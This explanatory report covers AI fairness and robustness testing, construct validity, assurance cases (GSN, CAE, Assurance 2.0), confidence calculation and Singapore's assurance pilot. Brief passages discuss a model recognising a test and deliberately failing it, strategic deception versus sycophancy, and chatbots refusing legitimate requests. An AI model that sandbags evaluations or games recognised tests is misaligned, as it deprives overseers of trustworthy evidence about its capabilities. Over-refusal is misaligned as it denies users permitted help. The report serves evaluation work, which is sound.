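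The result also depends on which groups are compared. Suppose the bank wrongly refuses 5% of young women and older men, and 9% of older women and young men, with equal numbers in each subgroup. The rate is then 7% for women, men, younger people and older people. Testing by gender or age alone shows no gap, although the rate for older women is 4 percentage points higher than for young women.

"The model is fair" therefore becomes a testable claim only after someone has chosen a metric, the groups to compare and the largest acceptable gap between them. People can reasonably disagree about each choice. A refused applicant may care most about the false positive rate, while a lender may care most about whether its refusals are correct. More data won't settle that disagreement, because Chouldechova describes fairness as "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one".

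### Robust to which changes?

A robustness claim has to specify the input changes, the metric and the largest drop the company will tolerate. The sample report gives an accuracy of 50% on the original data and 26% on the perturbed data. It calls the 24-point drop large but set no limit beforehand. The annex repeats the two figures but states that performance on both datasets is "the same".

The changes were also a poor choice. The toolkit used Boundary Attack, an algorithm that adds enough noise to an input to make the model get it wrong, then removes as much noise as it can while the model still gets it wrong. The algorithm was designed for images, and according to the report, nobody has tested it well on tables of data. In the printed example, an 86-year-old applicant with gender code 1 and an income of 64,570 becomes an applicant aged 0 with a gender code of about 233,600 and an income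 of about 154,521. No bank would receive that application, and a simple check on the form would reject it.

Accuracy is an odd metric for this kind of attack. If the attack always succeeds, any model's accuracy falls to zero. The useful number is how much noise the attack needed, which the report omits. The report gives a "successful perturbed rate" of 100% but doesn't explain how this fits with 26% accuracy.

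The 50% starting accuracy is also a problem. If the two classes are equally common, a coin toss would do as well. A model that approved everyone would also have 50% accuracy, with no drop at all, so it would count as perfectly robust despite being useless.

A better claim for the bank would be that accuracy falls by at most 2 points when applicants misstate their income by up to 5%. Suppose the bank measures 88% on the original applications and 87% on the altered ones. The claim holds for this sample, but the result has narrow limits:

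- It says nothing about other changes, such as a missing field, a larger misstatement or a recession that changes who defaults.
- If the bank altered the incomes at random, the result is an average. An applicant who tries many small changes to find one that gets a loan approved is looking for the worst case.
- Accuracy can stay the same while decisions change. If 3% of decisions go from right to wrong and another 3% from wrong to right, the drop is zero, but 6% of applicants got a different answer.
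- A 1-point drop overall could be a 10-point drop for a group that makes up a tenth of applicants.

The bank can test for most of these, but each test needs its own perturbations, metric and limit.

### When the model answers in words

Suppose the bank replaces its classifier with a language model that reads the application and writes a reply. Someone must then sort the replies into categories before counting them, and this sorting can change the result.

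One solution is to make the model give a decision. Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) did this for hiring, lending and medical triage in *AgentFairBench*. They gave each synthetic profile six different names, which signalled three racial groups and two genders. Everything else stayed the same, so a consistent difference in decisions must come from the name. This test needs no record of who repaid, which makes it much easier to run than an error-rate test. But it measures only whether the name changes the decision, so a model that refuses everybody passes, and so does one that ignores names but makes more mistakes with one group because of differences in income or work history.

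Language models can also give different answers to the same prompt, so testers need to know how much of the variation is noise. In an early draft, Morla and colleagues compared the spread of scores across the six names with the difference between two runs of the same prompt. The ratio was about 2.4, which they interpreted as a substantial disparity. But the highest and lowest of six random numbers are further apart, on average, than two random numbers. With normally distributed noise, the expected ratio is 2.25 even if the names have no effect, so nearly all of the apparent disparity came from the method.

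The corrected analysis covered 7,909 decisions by four models. In four combinations of model and prompt, hiring scores varied with the name by 0.16 to 0.31 standard deviations of the ordinary noise between runs. Names that signalled white men got the lowest scores in all four. Names also carry hints about social class, so race and gender may not fully explain the differences. The benchmark is about agents, but each decision was a single model call with no tools, so the results are only weak evidence about agents that take many steps.

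Fairness can also be measured with a multiple-choice test. *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores* (Tang, Truong and colleagues, 2026) ran two established fairness benchmarks on 13 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The study kept the questions the same and varied only the format. It used 11 ways of presenting the answer choices, had the model answer either before or after giving its reasons, and ran each of the 22 combinations five times. For a given model and category, format explained a median of 55% to 90% of the variance in scores, depending on which benchmark score was used.

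Only the format and random sampling varied within each comparison, so that percentage shows that format matters more than sampling noise, not that it matters more than real differences between models. The rankings are stronger evidence that format matters more than model differences, because models often moved from one end of the ranking to the other when the format changed. The direction of bias could also flip. For GLM 4.7 Flash, the bias score on physical appearance ranged from +0.122 to −0.002 on a scale from −1 to 1. Tang and colleagues call this a 57-fold difference, which makes the change sound larger than it is because the smaller score is almost zero, but a company could honestly report either score.

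Tang and colleagues propose watching behaviour in conversation instead. They gave one of two copies of a model a demographic identity, had the copies discuss a question, and measured how often each gave way after a disagreement. Over 8 million transcripts, they found patterns that were stable for each model across benchmarks. That stability is an improvement, but a tendency to give way to certain people in a discussion is a different property from a tendency to refuse them loans.

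Fairness is hardest to measure in free text. *Quantifying Fairness in LLMs Beyond Tokens* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) splits long answers into separate claims and tests whether answers for different groups differ more than answers within the same group. This accounts for random variation, but a difference in content is not always unfair. Good advice on pregnancy, for example, should depend on who is asking.

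*Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (Staab, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) generates realistic open-ended questions and repeatedly alters them to find areas where models are likely to show bias. It also records whether a model refuses to answer for one group but not another. Every model tested showed persistent bias in some scenarios. Because the method searches for bad cases, the result is good evidence that the bias exists but doesn't show how often ordinary users encounter it.

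Robustness testing changes less for generative AI than fairness testing does. *AI Verify Testing Framework For Traditional and Generative AI* has testers add typos, synonyms, changed punctuation or adversarial edits to benchmark prompts, then apply the same metric again. This works well if each question has a known answer. For open-ended replies, testers also have to decide when two differently worded answers count as the same.

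### Whether the number measures the claim

Construct validity is how well a measurement captures what it is supposed to measure. The term comes from psychology, where researchers needed tests for things, such as personality, that they could not observe directly.

*Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel et al., 2025) distinguishes a criterion, which can be measured directly, such as the rate of wrongful refusals, from a construct, which is abstract, such as fairness. The further a claim goes beyond what testers measured, the more evidence it needs. For example, a high score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, is good evidence that a model can answer such questions, but much weaker evidence that it has general reasoning abilities. The paper adds that even a perfect measurement can lead to an invalid claim if the threshold doesn't suit the situation.

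*Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2024) describes four levels from an idea to a number. In the bank's case, the background concept is fairness. The systematised concept is a precise version of it, such as equal rates of wrongful refusal. The instrument is the test on past borrowers, and the measurements are the results for each applicant. Wallach and colleagues think AI researchers tend to jump from the background concept to the instrument. The sample credit report does roughly this when it describes fairness as making the same decision after an attribute changes but then measures false discovery rates.

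One way to check a test's validity is to compare it with other tests. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that a test should agree with tests of the same construct (convergent validity) and be distinguishable from tests of other things (discriminant validity). A fairness score that mostly rises and falls with a model's ability to follow formatting instructions lacks discriminant validity.

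The largest review of the problem is by Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, mostly from 2018 to 2024, and narrowed them down by keyword, with a language model and then by hand. A team of 29 experts reviewed the 445 benchmark papers that remained. Their main results were:

- 78.2% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested.
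- 53.4% gave evidence that the benchmark was a valid measure.
- 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.
- Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks.

Some of these precise figures rest on uncertain judgements. When two reviewers coded the same paper, their agreement averaged 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without publishing at a conference. But the low rate of statistical testing is hard to dismiss, especially given how much of the gap in the AgentFairBench draft turned out to be noise.

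Bean and colleagues give GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, as an example of a fairly good benchmark. It defines its task clearly and uses original questions. But it tests reading comprehension and reasoning together, and models do significantly worse on new questions of the same kind, probably because the original questions had leaked into their training data.

Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) found further problems in the 210 safety benchmarks they reviewed for *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* Among these benchmarks, 81% tested only for known, predefined risks, and 79% relied mainly or entirely on pass/fail rates. Only 36 distinguished between more and less severe harm, and only 14 of those gave a principled reason for their scale.

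Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying the share of harmful requests that a model answers by how common such requests are in real use. Claude 3 Haiku had similar refusal rates for self-harm prompts (97.8%) and hateful or toxic ones (95.1%), but the estimated exposure was about six times as high for the second kind, at roughly 7 in 100,000 queries compared with 1 in 100,000. The model answered about twice the share of those prompts, and such requests are almost three times as common. The paper's figures for violence and sexual content don't follow from its inputs, apparently because two rows were mixed up. The estimate assumes that real requests are as easy to refuse as the benchmark's prompts, and it doesn't measure how much harm an answer does.

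Fairness tests for language models have similar weaknesses. *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025) found that many widely used datasets represent groups unevenly or contain flawed labels, either of which can distort a fairness claim. *Intersectional Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that some test questions deliberately give too little information to answer, and when a model correctly declines to choose, there is little for subgroup metrics to compare.

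Researchers now ask the same questions about tests of advanced models. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) includes a rubric for scoring such studies. To get the best rating for construct validity, a study must define its construct precisely, address other explanations such as memorisation, and separate the construct from similar ones, for example strategic deception from sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). A model that gives a false answer in a deception test may only be agreeing with the user, and a simple count of false answers would not distinguish the two.

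## Ways to write out the argument: GSN, CAE and Assurance 2.0

Suppose a test finds that a bank's loan model makes mistakes 4 percentage points more often with one gender than the other. Someone still has to explain why that result would justify the claim that the model does not discriminate by gender. Safety engineers have spent more than thirty years developing ways to write out such explanations so that others can check them.

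### A small case in two notations

Researchers at the University of York developed Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) in the 1990s. It is the most used diagram notation for assurance cases, according to Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs as Judges*. A GSN diagram is a tree with six main kinds of element:

- A **goal** is a claim.
- A **strategy** explains how lower goals support a higher one.
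- A **solution** is an item of evidence.
- **Context** is information that a reader needs to interpret a goal, such as a definition.
- An **assumption** is a statement that the writer relies on without supporting it.
- A **justification** is a reason for choosing a particular goal or strategy.

Arrows with solid heads link each goal to whatever supports it, and arrows with hollow heads attach the context, assumptions and justifications. A hollow diamond under a goal means that its support is still incomplete.

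Here is a small assurance case for the loan model, written as a table instead of a diagram. The 4-point gap comes from ABC Company's sample report, where it is the largest gap, and everything else is fictional.

| Label | Element | Content |
| --- | --- | --- |
| G1 | Goal | The loan model does not discriminate by gender |
| C1 | Context | "Discriminate" means making more mistakes with one gender, or deciding differently on two applications that differ only in gender |
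| S1 | Strategy | Argue separately for each meaning |
| J1 | Justification | The bank's lawyers advise that these two meanings cover its legal duties |
| G2 | Goal | The share of predictions that turn out wrong differs by at most 5 points between genders |
| A1 | Assumption | Future applicants resemble past borrowers |
| Sn1 | Solution | A test report with a largest gap of 4 points |
| G3 | Goal (undeveloped) | Changing only the gender on an application never changes the decision |

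The test report supports G2 as long as A1 holds. G1 depends on both G2 and G3, but G3 has no evidence, so the bank cannot yet claim that its model does not discriminate.

On AI Verify's checklist, ABC Company could answer Yes for the kind of test that G3 needs without giving a result. In a GSN diagram, it would have to attach a result to G3 or leave the diamond that marks G3 as undeveloped. The diagram also shows which claims depend on which evidence, while the checklist's 112 answers don't show how they depend on each other. If the bank retrains its model, Sn1 is out of date, and anyone can follow the arrows up from it to see that G2 and G1 have lost their support.

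Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE) has three main elements. A claim corresponds to a GSN goal, an argument to a strategy, and evidence to a solution. The writer puts definitions like those in C1 into the claims or their accompanying text, and can turn J1 and A1 into further claims that need their own evidence. For the bank, checking A1 matters much more than choosing between GSN and CAE.

### The stricter rules of Assurance 2.0

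Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) proposed a more rigorous version of CAE in *Assurance 2.0*. Their main criticism of assurance cases is that many steps are inductive, meaning the lower claims suggest the higher one without guaranteeing it. They want every step to be deductive if possible, so that the higher claim must be true if the lower ones are.

The step from G2 and G3 to G1 is inductive as it stands, because the model might discriminate in some third way. The bank can make it deductive by adding a **side-claim**, a condition under which the step is valid. Here the side-claim is that the two meanings in C1 are the only ones that matter. The logic is then:

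(side-claim and all subclaims) → parent claim

The side-claim needs its own evidence, like G2 and G3. If the bank suspects a gap but can't say what it is, it can add a claim labelled "something missing here". Nobody can support that claim, so it stays in the diagram as a reminder.

Assurance 2.0 started with five kinds of step, which its designers call blocks:

| Block | What the step does | Example from the loan case |
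| --- | --- | --- |
| Concretion | Makes a vague claim precise | "Does not discriminate" becomes the two meanings in C1 |
| Decomposition | Splits a claim into parts | One subclaim for each meaning |
| Substitution | Moves from a claim about one thing to a claim about another | A result for past borrowers becomes a claim about future applicants |
| Calculation | Works out one quantity from others | The gap comes from two error rates |
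| Evidence incorporation | Turns a document into a claim about what it records | The test report records a largest gap of 4 points |

The bank is most likely to go wrong in the substitution step. *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2022) recommends separating a claim about "something measured" from a claim about "something useful". Its example is the US Army Air Force's attempt to decide where to add armour to its planes in the Second World War. Planes returning from combat had 1.73 bullet holes per square foot in the fuselage but only 1.11 in the engines. These figures measured damage, while the useful claim was about survival. The statistician Abraham Wald realised that the data came only from planes that had survived. The missing planes had probably been hit in the engines, so he recommended putting the armour there. The bank's data have the same weakness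 because they cover only people who received loans.

Assurance 2.0 also moves general knowledge out of individual cases and into reusable **theories**. In one teaching example, a father wants to know whether his son's friend Tim is a safe driver. The argument is that Tim meets the legal requirements, has had no accidents, has a good reputation and has nothing going on in his life that would make him drive worse than usual. Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that a reader can tell whether these are the right four topics. They would rather have specialists develop a theory of safe driving by young men, with accident statistics and outside review. The case for Tim, or for any other young driver, could then cite the theory and show that it applies to that driver.

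A theory of how to estimate error rates from past borrowers would be similarly useful to every lender. Developers of advanced models would need a theory of how far a model's failure on tests shows that it lacks an ability, but they have no established one to cite. Bloomfield and Rushby themselves warn that it may be infeasible to find reasons to trust a machine learning system after it is built, because such systems lack the designed structure that would supply those reasons. Even so, an outside review listed by Rushby applied Assurance 2.0 to Google DeepMind's tests for dangerous capabilities.

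### Looking for reasons to doubt the case

A defeater is a specific reason to doubt part of a case. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases*, a 2024 paper, distinguishes three kinds by what they attack:

- A **rebutting** defeater is a reason to think a claim is false. For example, this month's applications might show a gap of 8 points.
- An **undermining** defeater is a reason to distrust the evidence. The bank may have tested so few people that a measured gap of 4 points is compatible with a true gap of 8.
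- An **undercutting** defeater is a reason why the conclusion might not follow even from true premises. The model could penalise part-time work so heavily that it refuses far more women than men, and still satisfy G2 and G3.

The bank can respond to a defeater by showing that it is mistaken, correcting the argument or changing the model. It can also accept the doubt as a residual risk if it has considered how likely the problem is and how much harm it would do.

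People who build a case for their own system tend to notice evidence in its favour. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore suggest that a separate team write a countercase, which argues that the main claim is false. This team has the easier job, since one strong defeater is enough. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) likewise recommends that developers of advanced AI bring in "safety-case red-teamers" from outside the company.

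Counting resolved defeaters is an unreliable way to measure progress. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a notation in which 8|10 means that the team has resolved eight out of ten defeaters. This doesn't mean 80% confidence, because the two remaining defeaters could be the serious ones. A team can also improve its score by inventing trivial doubts and dismissing them. *Defeater Cards* (2026) warns about such "confidence-inflating" defeaters and proposes recording the reasons, assumptions and possible impact behind each defeater. This record is most useful for dismissed defeaters, because a reviewer can use it to check whether the team was right to dismiss them.

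Assurance 2.0 requires confidence that is **indefeasible**, meaning that the team has dealt with all the doubts it found and is confident that no credible doubt remains that would change the decision. This is less than certainty, so an aircraft designer might build a system that survives any two faults, accept the small chance of a third, and record that decision in the case. Small doubts can also add up, so a team might accept ten minor warnings from an automated tool that only a human can check, but not a hundred.

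The standard sets a stopping point for the team, but people still have to judge which doubts are credible. That is reasonably manageable for a braking system with a long record of known failures. It is much harder for a claim that an AI system lacks a capability, because even after many failed attempts to elicit the capability, it can remain credible that better elicitation would succeed.

### How much a piece of evidence weighs

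A common way to judge evidence is to ask how probable the claim is once the evidence is in. This can mislead, because the claim may have been probable beforehand. Bloomfield and Rushby prefer measures of how much difference the evidence makes, which philosophers call confirmation measures. One comes from the wartime codebreaking of Alan Turing and I. J. Good, and compares how likely the evidence is if the claim is true with how likely it is if the claim is false:

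likelihood ratio = P(evidence | claim true) / P(evidence | claim false)

Good used the logarithm of this ratio. A ratio of 1 means the evidence is worthless, and a larger ratio means stronger support. The updated odds are the prior odds multiplied by the ratio.

*Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) gives an example about software testing. Correct software passes the tests 98.53% of the time and incorrect software passes 33.07% of the time, so a pass has a likelihood ratio of about 3. After a pass, the software is 99.49% likely to be correct, but the example's starting assumptions already put that probability at about 98.5%. If the starting odds were even, the same pass would raise the probability to only 75%.

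The 33.07% can't be right, though. Under their inputs, incorrect software passes 5% of the time if the method of judging the results is sound and 30% if it isn't, so no mixture of the two can exceed 30%. The printed inputs give about 14%, and a ratio of about 7. Bloomfield and Rushby say they chose the inputs arbitrarily and the relationships matter more than the values, which is fair for an illustration. But the error is hard to spot in a figure with two decimal places, and a real assurance case could easily contain one like it.

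The same calculation shows why elicitation matters so much for claims that a model lacks an ability. Suppose a model fails a hacking test that a model without the ability would fail 99% of the time (all numbers here are invented). If the testers made little effort to elicit the ability, a model that had it might still fail 60% of the time. The ratio is then 1.65, which raises the probability that the model lacks the ability from 50% to 62%. If the testers worked hard enough that a capable model would fail only 10% of the time, the same reported failure gives a ratio of 9.9 and raises the probability from 50% to 91%.

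If the model recognises the test and fails on purpose, it fails whether or not it has the ability, so the ratio is close to 1.

Repeating a test usually adds less evidence than the first run did. If one prompt fails to bring out an ability, similar prompts will probably fail too. Bloomfield and Rushby use Bayes' rule to show that the best additional evidence would be surprising given the earlier evidence alone, but expected if the claim is also true. For software, they suggest following successful tests with an analysis of the code. For a language model, a hundred more prompts are likely to add less evidence than one attempt to bring out the ability through training.

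They don't require numbers here and usually accept "low", "medium" or "high". The exercise is useful because the team has to ask how likely the same result would be if the claim were false. If the answer is "quite likely", the team should be worried, even without a precise figure.

### Putting a probability on a whole case

Combining such judgements into one probability for the main claim is much more controversial, though decision-makers have good reason to want one. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) points out that a defeater in the usual qualitative form either refutes its target or leaves it unchanged. It therefore can't express a small remaining doubt. *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) treats probability as one of four perspectives on confidence, alongside logical soundness, the search for defeaters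 and residual risks.

Barrett and colleagues tried to calculate such a probability for part of a published template. The template argues that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk because it lacks the ability to cause the harm. The part they chose has seven components, all of which have to hold. To be 95% confident in the whole, they found, a developer has to be 99.3% confident in each component. They used the two methods that Assurance 2.0 offered at the time:

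- **Product:** multiply the confidences. 0.993⁷ is about 0.95.
- **Sum of doubts:** add up the doubts. Seven doubts of 0.7% make 4.9%, which leaves about 95%.

The first method assumes that the components are independent. The second gives a lower limit without that assumption.

Other confidence figures from the same study were far below 99.3%. The claim that the developer would take a dangerous function out of service within a week depended on detecting a new kind of attack within a day (48% confidence), updating the safety case within five days (81%) and taking the system offline within another day (56%). Multiplying these figures gives 21.8% confidence in the claim, while subtracting the sum of the three doubts from 100% leaves none.

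Barrett and colleagues conclude that reaching very high confidence in a full case would be hard, especially where the case depends on judgements about the future. They add that their result applies only to arguments in which every part is necessary, and that several different arguments for the same claim might give higher confidence. They still recommend trying to quantify confidence, because doing so exposes weaknesses in the case.

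Bloomfield and Rushby had already noticed how fast the results of these calculations shrink. If every step rests on four claims and each item of evidence at the bottom deserves 99% confidence, the product is 96% after one level, 85% after two, 52% after three and less than 8% after four. Adding evidence lowers the product, even if the new evidence makes the case more convincing to a sensible reader.

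Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA made a broader criticism. They took 12 proposals for calculating confidence, altered the examples that the proposals' own authors had used, and found that every method could give implausible results. Bloomfield and Rushby describe several of these counterexamples:

- One case argued that a system was safe because engineers had eliminated every hazard on a list. When confidence that the list was complete fell from 85% to 0.01%, confidence in safety fell only from 89.5% to 86.4%.
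- With some methods, nineteen strong claims can hide one very weak claim that the argument needs.
- Averaging a claim at 95% with another at 50% gives 72.5%. If someone splits the first claim into ten claims at 95% each, the average rises to 90.9%, although nobody has learned anything.

Bloomfield and Rushby have a good answer to the first counterexample. They reply that these methods try to judge an argument's soundness and strength at the same time. Assurance 2.0 calculates a number only for cases that reviewers have already judged sound, and no reviewer would accept a hazard list with 0.01% confidence. Their method also multiplies by confidence in the side-claim, so even if someone did the calculation, the result would be 0.009%.

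Their answer to the third is weaker. They call the split contrived, because an argument normally divides in a natural way and smaller claims would have less evidence behind them. This answer relies on the assessor to lower the numbers by the right amount, and an assessor who wants a higher score can still find a natural-looking way to split a claim.

Under the rule about sound cases, nobody should multiply the figures in Barrett and colleagues' example, because a claim at 48% is more likely false than true. Bloomfield and Rushby multiply them anyway to illustrate their method, and get the same 21.8%. They consider the product exact here because each stage depends on the one before it.

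For general use, however, they no longer recommend either of their old methods. Their replacement picks a formula according to how the parts of an argument relate to each other. For three parts with confidence of 90%, 85% and 80%, it matters a great deal which formula the assessor picks:

| How the parts relate | Calculation | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All are necessary, and the assessor knows nothing about how they depend on each other | 1 − sum of doubts | 55% or more |
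| All are necessary and independent | Product | 61.2% |
| Each covers a different third of the possible problems | Average | 85% |
| Each is a separate check on the same problems, and the checks fail independently | 1 − product of doubts | 99.7% |

Under the same formulas, 35% confidence in each of Barrett and colleagues' seven components would be enough for 95% confidence overall if the components were independent checks on the same problem instead of all being necessary.

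So the dispute is largely about whether the parts of a case are independent. Tests of an AI model often aren't, because a model that recognises one test may well recognise the others. Seven reassuring results could then have a single cause, and the formula that gives the highest confidence would be wrong. Bloomfield and Rushby require a side-claim that the checks are independent, and multiply the combined confidence in the checks by the confidence in that side-claim. In their example, two checks at 95% and 90% combine to 99.5%, but 90% confidence in the side-claim reduces this to about 89.5%.

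Verbal and numerical estimates of probability have both misled decision-makers. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion, officials interpreted "fair chance" differently. Before the Challenger disaster, managers relied on a numerical risk estimate that was far too low, despite engineers' concerns about seals in cold weather. On this evidence, a calculated probability is useful for finding the weak parts of a case and comparing two versions of it, but it isn't reliable enough to justify telling a regulator that an advanced model is 95% safe.

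A different approach is to put the probability inside the claim, for example "the chance of damage above $1 billion is at most 1%", and argue for that claim directly. Bloomfield and Rushby prefer this when the goal is to establish a probability, because whoever writes the argument then has to explain where the number comes from.

Even a modest number can be useful in combination with a track record. Let c be the confidence that a system has no dangerous fault, and p the chance that a faulty system fails each time someone uses it. The chance of n uses without a dangerous failure is:

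c + (1 − c) × (1 − p)ⁿ

With c at 0.9, this never falls below 90%, however often people use the system. That still isn't enough for aviation, since one in ten aircraft types could have a dangerous fault. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that regulators in effect rely on experience to supply the remaining confidence. Test flights justify a few months of service by a small fleet, and those months justify the next few with a larger one. This works because the design stays largely the same and investigators examine every accident. An AI developer that replaces its model every few months keeps losing part of its track record, and it may never hear about some misuse.

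### The arguments that AI developers use

Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, reviewed existing work on AI safety cases and sorted their contents into types:

| Element | Types |
| --- | --- |
| Claims | Assertion-based, constraint-based, capability-based |
| Arguments | Demonstrative, comparative, causal or explanatory, risk-based, normative |
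| Evidence | Empirical, mechanistic, comparative, expert-driven, formal methods, operational or field data, model-based |

The types overlap by design, so one argument can be both comparative and risk-based. One reason for having them is that organisations use the same words differently. For example, two teams may mean different things by "robustness claim". Lee and colleagues also provide reusable templates and apply their approach to an AI system that helps a government evaluate bids for contracts.

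Lee and colleagues' account of AI evaluation fits badly with the strict logic of Assurance 2.0. Many AI systems have no settled right answers to test against, so developers argue that a system is no worse than the people or software it replaces, or rely on proxies such as expert agreement. Lee and colleagues accept that this shifts the reasoning from deduction towards induction and statistics. Bloomfield and Rushby would want the developer to mark the resulting gap in the argument as a doubt, and the two positions are compatible if the developer does so. A developer can reasonably claim that a bid-evaluation system is no worse than the current process, but that doesn't establish that the current process is acceptable.

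The taxonomy can help a reviewer notice that a case relies entirely on one family of evidence, but naming an argument's type doesn't make the argument strong. For example, the empirical evidence for an inability claim could come from a year of expert red-teaming or from a single afternoon of it.

### What a diagram cannot supply

A diagram can have every box and arrow filled in even if A1 is false, and it can't make a system safe. Bloomfield and Rushby stress that an assurance case only sets out the reasons why a system has a property, and that those reasons have to come from how people designed and built the system.

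Size is a more practical problem. The loan case fits in eight rows, but the safety case for an air traffic control system can exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents, according to Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues. Reviewers usually know much less about the system than its developers do. They may have to find the argument in the documents before they can assess it, and some check the presentation instead of the reasoning.

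Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues tested whether four language models, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1, could take over some of this work. The models found real problems in assurance cases, but they also invented others and made comments too general to be useful, so the researchers concluded that human reviewers were still necessary. Those models are now well behind the best available. A stronger model would probably be better at spotting an unsupported goal like G3, but someone would still have to collect data to find out whether future applicants resemble past borrowers.

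## Trials and studies of assurance in practice

Evidence about what happens when organisations use these methods comes from a few small trials, some interviews and one very well documented failure. Singapore ran the largest trial.

### Seventeen applications in Singapore

In February 2025, AI Verify Foundation and its parent agency IMDA began pairing organisations that use generative AI with specialist testing firms. AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) covers 17 applications and 16 testing firms. About half of these organisations were in Singapore, and the rest came from eight other places, including Germany, Taiwan and the US. PwC tested a tool that drafts emails for wealth managers at Standard Chartered, and Fairly AI tested one that screens job candidates. The rules required an outside tester and an application that was live or about to go live. The tester had to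 run technical tests on the whole application, so testing only the underlying language model or checking paperwork was not enough.

Each organisation first decided which risks mattered most. Inaccuracy came up in 15 of the 17 applications, breaches of rules specific to the use in nine, unsafe content in nine and unfair bias in five. The teams then had to find a number for each risk:

| Application | Risk | Metric |
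| --- | --- | --- |
| Candidate screening (MIND Interview) | Unfair bias | Ratios of selection rates by sex, by race and by both together |
| Client emails (Standard Chartered) | Inaccuracy | Rates of hallucination and contradiction |
| Client emails (Standard Chartered) | Lack of robustness | Similarity of drafts generated from the same input |
| Airport chatbot (Changi Airport) | Refusing legitimate requests | Share of refused requests that the chatbot should have answered |
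| Anti-money-laundering assistant (Tookitaki) | Inaccuracy | Whether amounts, dates, names and critical instructions are present and correct |

Some standard metrics were ambiguous. A "faithfulness" score can measure how much of an answer the source documents support, or how much of it they don't contradict. An invented detail that the documents never mention lowers the score under the first definition but not under the second. Scores that weight every fact in a summary equally can also mislead, since a summary of a colonoscopy report with the wrong number of polyps may be useless even if the rest is correct. Martin Saerbeck of the testing firm Aiquris said that running tests and computing numbers "is the easy part", and that the hard part was choosing the tests and interpreting the results.

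The most common difficulty, reported by 13 of the 17 teams, was finding test data. Testers used standard benchmarks on only five applications, because no benchmark covers a particular company's documents. Most testers wrote their own cases, used old records or had a language model generate unusual scenarios. Some could not get enough access to the application, or got different answers when they repeated the same input. Fourteen testers used language models to judge the output, mostly with people checking a sample of the judgements.

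Many of the tests took only 50 to 100 hours of work in total over two to four weeks. Most testers used only a few hundred cases, although two used tens or even hundreds of thousands. If each prompt independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a failure, 300 prompts will reveal it only about 3% of the time, and 10,000 prompts 63% of the time. Catching it with 99.99% confidence takes about 92,000 prompts, far more than the 10,000 or so given in a guest article in the report by a co-founder of the testing firm Guardrails AI.

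The organisers did not ask to see the test results, so their report can't show how many applications did well, whether anyone fixed the problems that testers found, or whether a bad result ever stopped a launch. Participants wanted future standards to ensure that two testers would reach the same conclusion about the same system, but the report can't show whether they would now. Two firms did test Changi Airport's chatbot, but one attacked it while the other simulated ordinary passengers.

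### What the testers did at Changi General Hospital

One case study, from Changi General Hospital, is detailed enough to follow the reasoning. The hospital has an application that reads colonoscopy and tissue reports, extracts eight key facts, such as the number and size of polyps, and recommends when the patient should come back. The recommendation is supposed to follow US guidelines. A popular open-source tool already scored the quality of the summaries automatically, but the hospital wasn't sure the score was reliable enough to replace checking every summary by hand.

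AI Verify Foundation's *CGH x Softserve* (2025) explains how the consultancy SoftServe split the problem up. It took about 100 anonymised reports for which specialists had supplied the right answers, and planned five tests:

- **Test A** compared the application's facts with the specialists' facts.
- **Test B** compared the application's recommendation with the specialists' recommendation.
- **Test C** looked for contradictions among the extracted facts. If the application found no adenomas (a type of polyp), for example, it should not give a size for the largest one.
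- **Test D** used a Python version of the guidelines to check whether the application's recommendation followed from its own facts.
- **Test E** would have checked the specialists' answers for consistency, but SoftServe did not run it during the pilot.

The scores are confidential, but the case study reports that testers sometimes saw the application get a fact wrong and still give the right recommendation. A test of the final output alone would have counted these cases as successes. Because several criteria can lead to the same recommendation, a mistake that makes no difference for one patient may matter a great deal for another. This is good evidence for testing the intermediate steps, at least when they are as easy to separate as they are here.

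The testers also found that their Python code left out some unusual cases. Without Test E, a disagreement could mean that either the application or the specialists' answer was wrong. The sample was also small. An application that gets 3% of reports wrong still has about a 5% chance of a perfect score on 100 reports, and the case study mentions that estimating real-world accuracy might require 1,000 examples.

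The whole exercise took about 30 hours. The hospital had hoped to deploy the tool widely without manual verification, but the case study concludes that an expert has to stay involved while the hospital introduces the tool and afterwards.

The pilot led to a permanent programme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, which the OECD lists as running since 7 July 2025.

### Asking the people who built the system

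The Singapore pilot excluded process checks. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework, built at Carnegie Mellon University, that relies on them heavily. An outside assessor interviews everyone involved with a system, from executives to the people it affects, and collects data, code and documents. For each stage of the project, the assessor separately grades how the team worked and what resulted as lagging, basic, intermediate or industry-leading. The final report gives the whole system one of four grades, the lowest of which means the assessor did not get enough access to judge.

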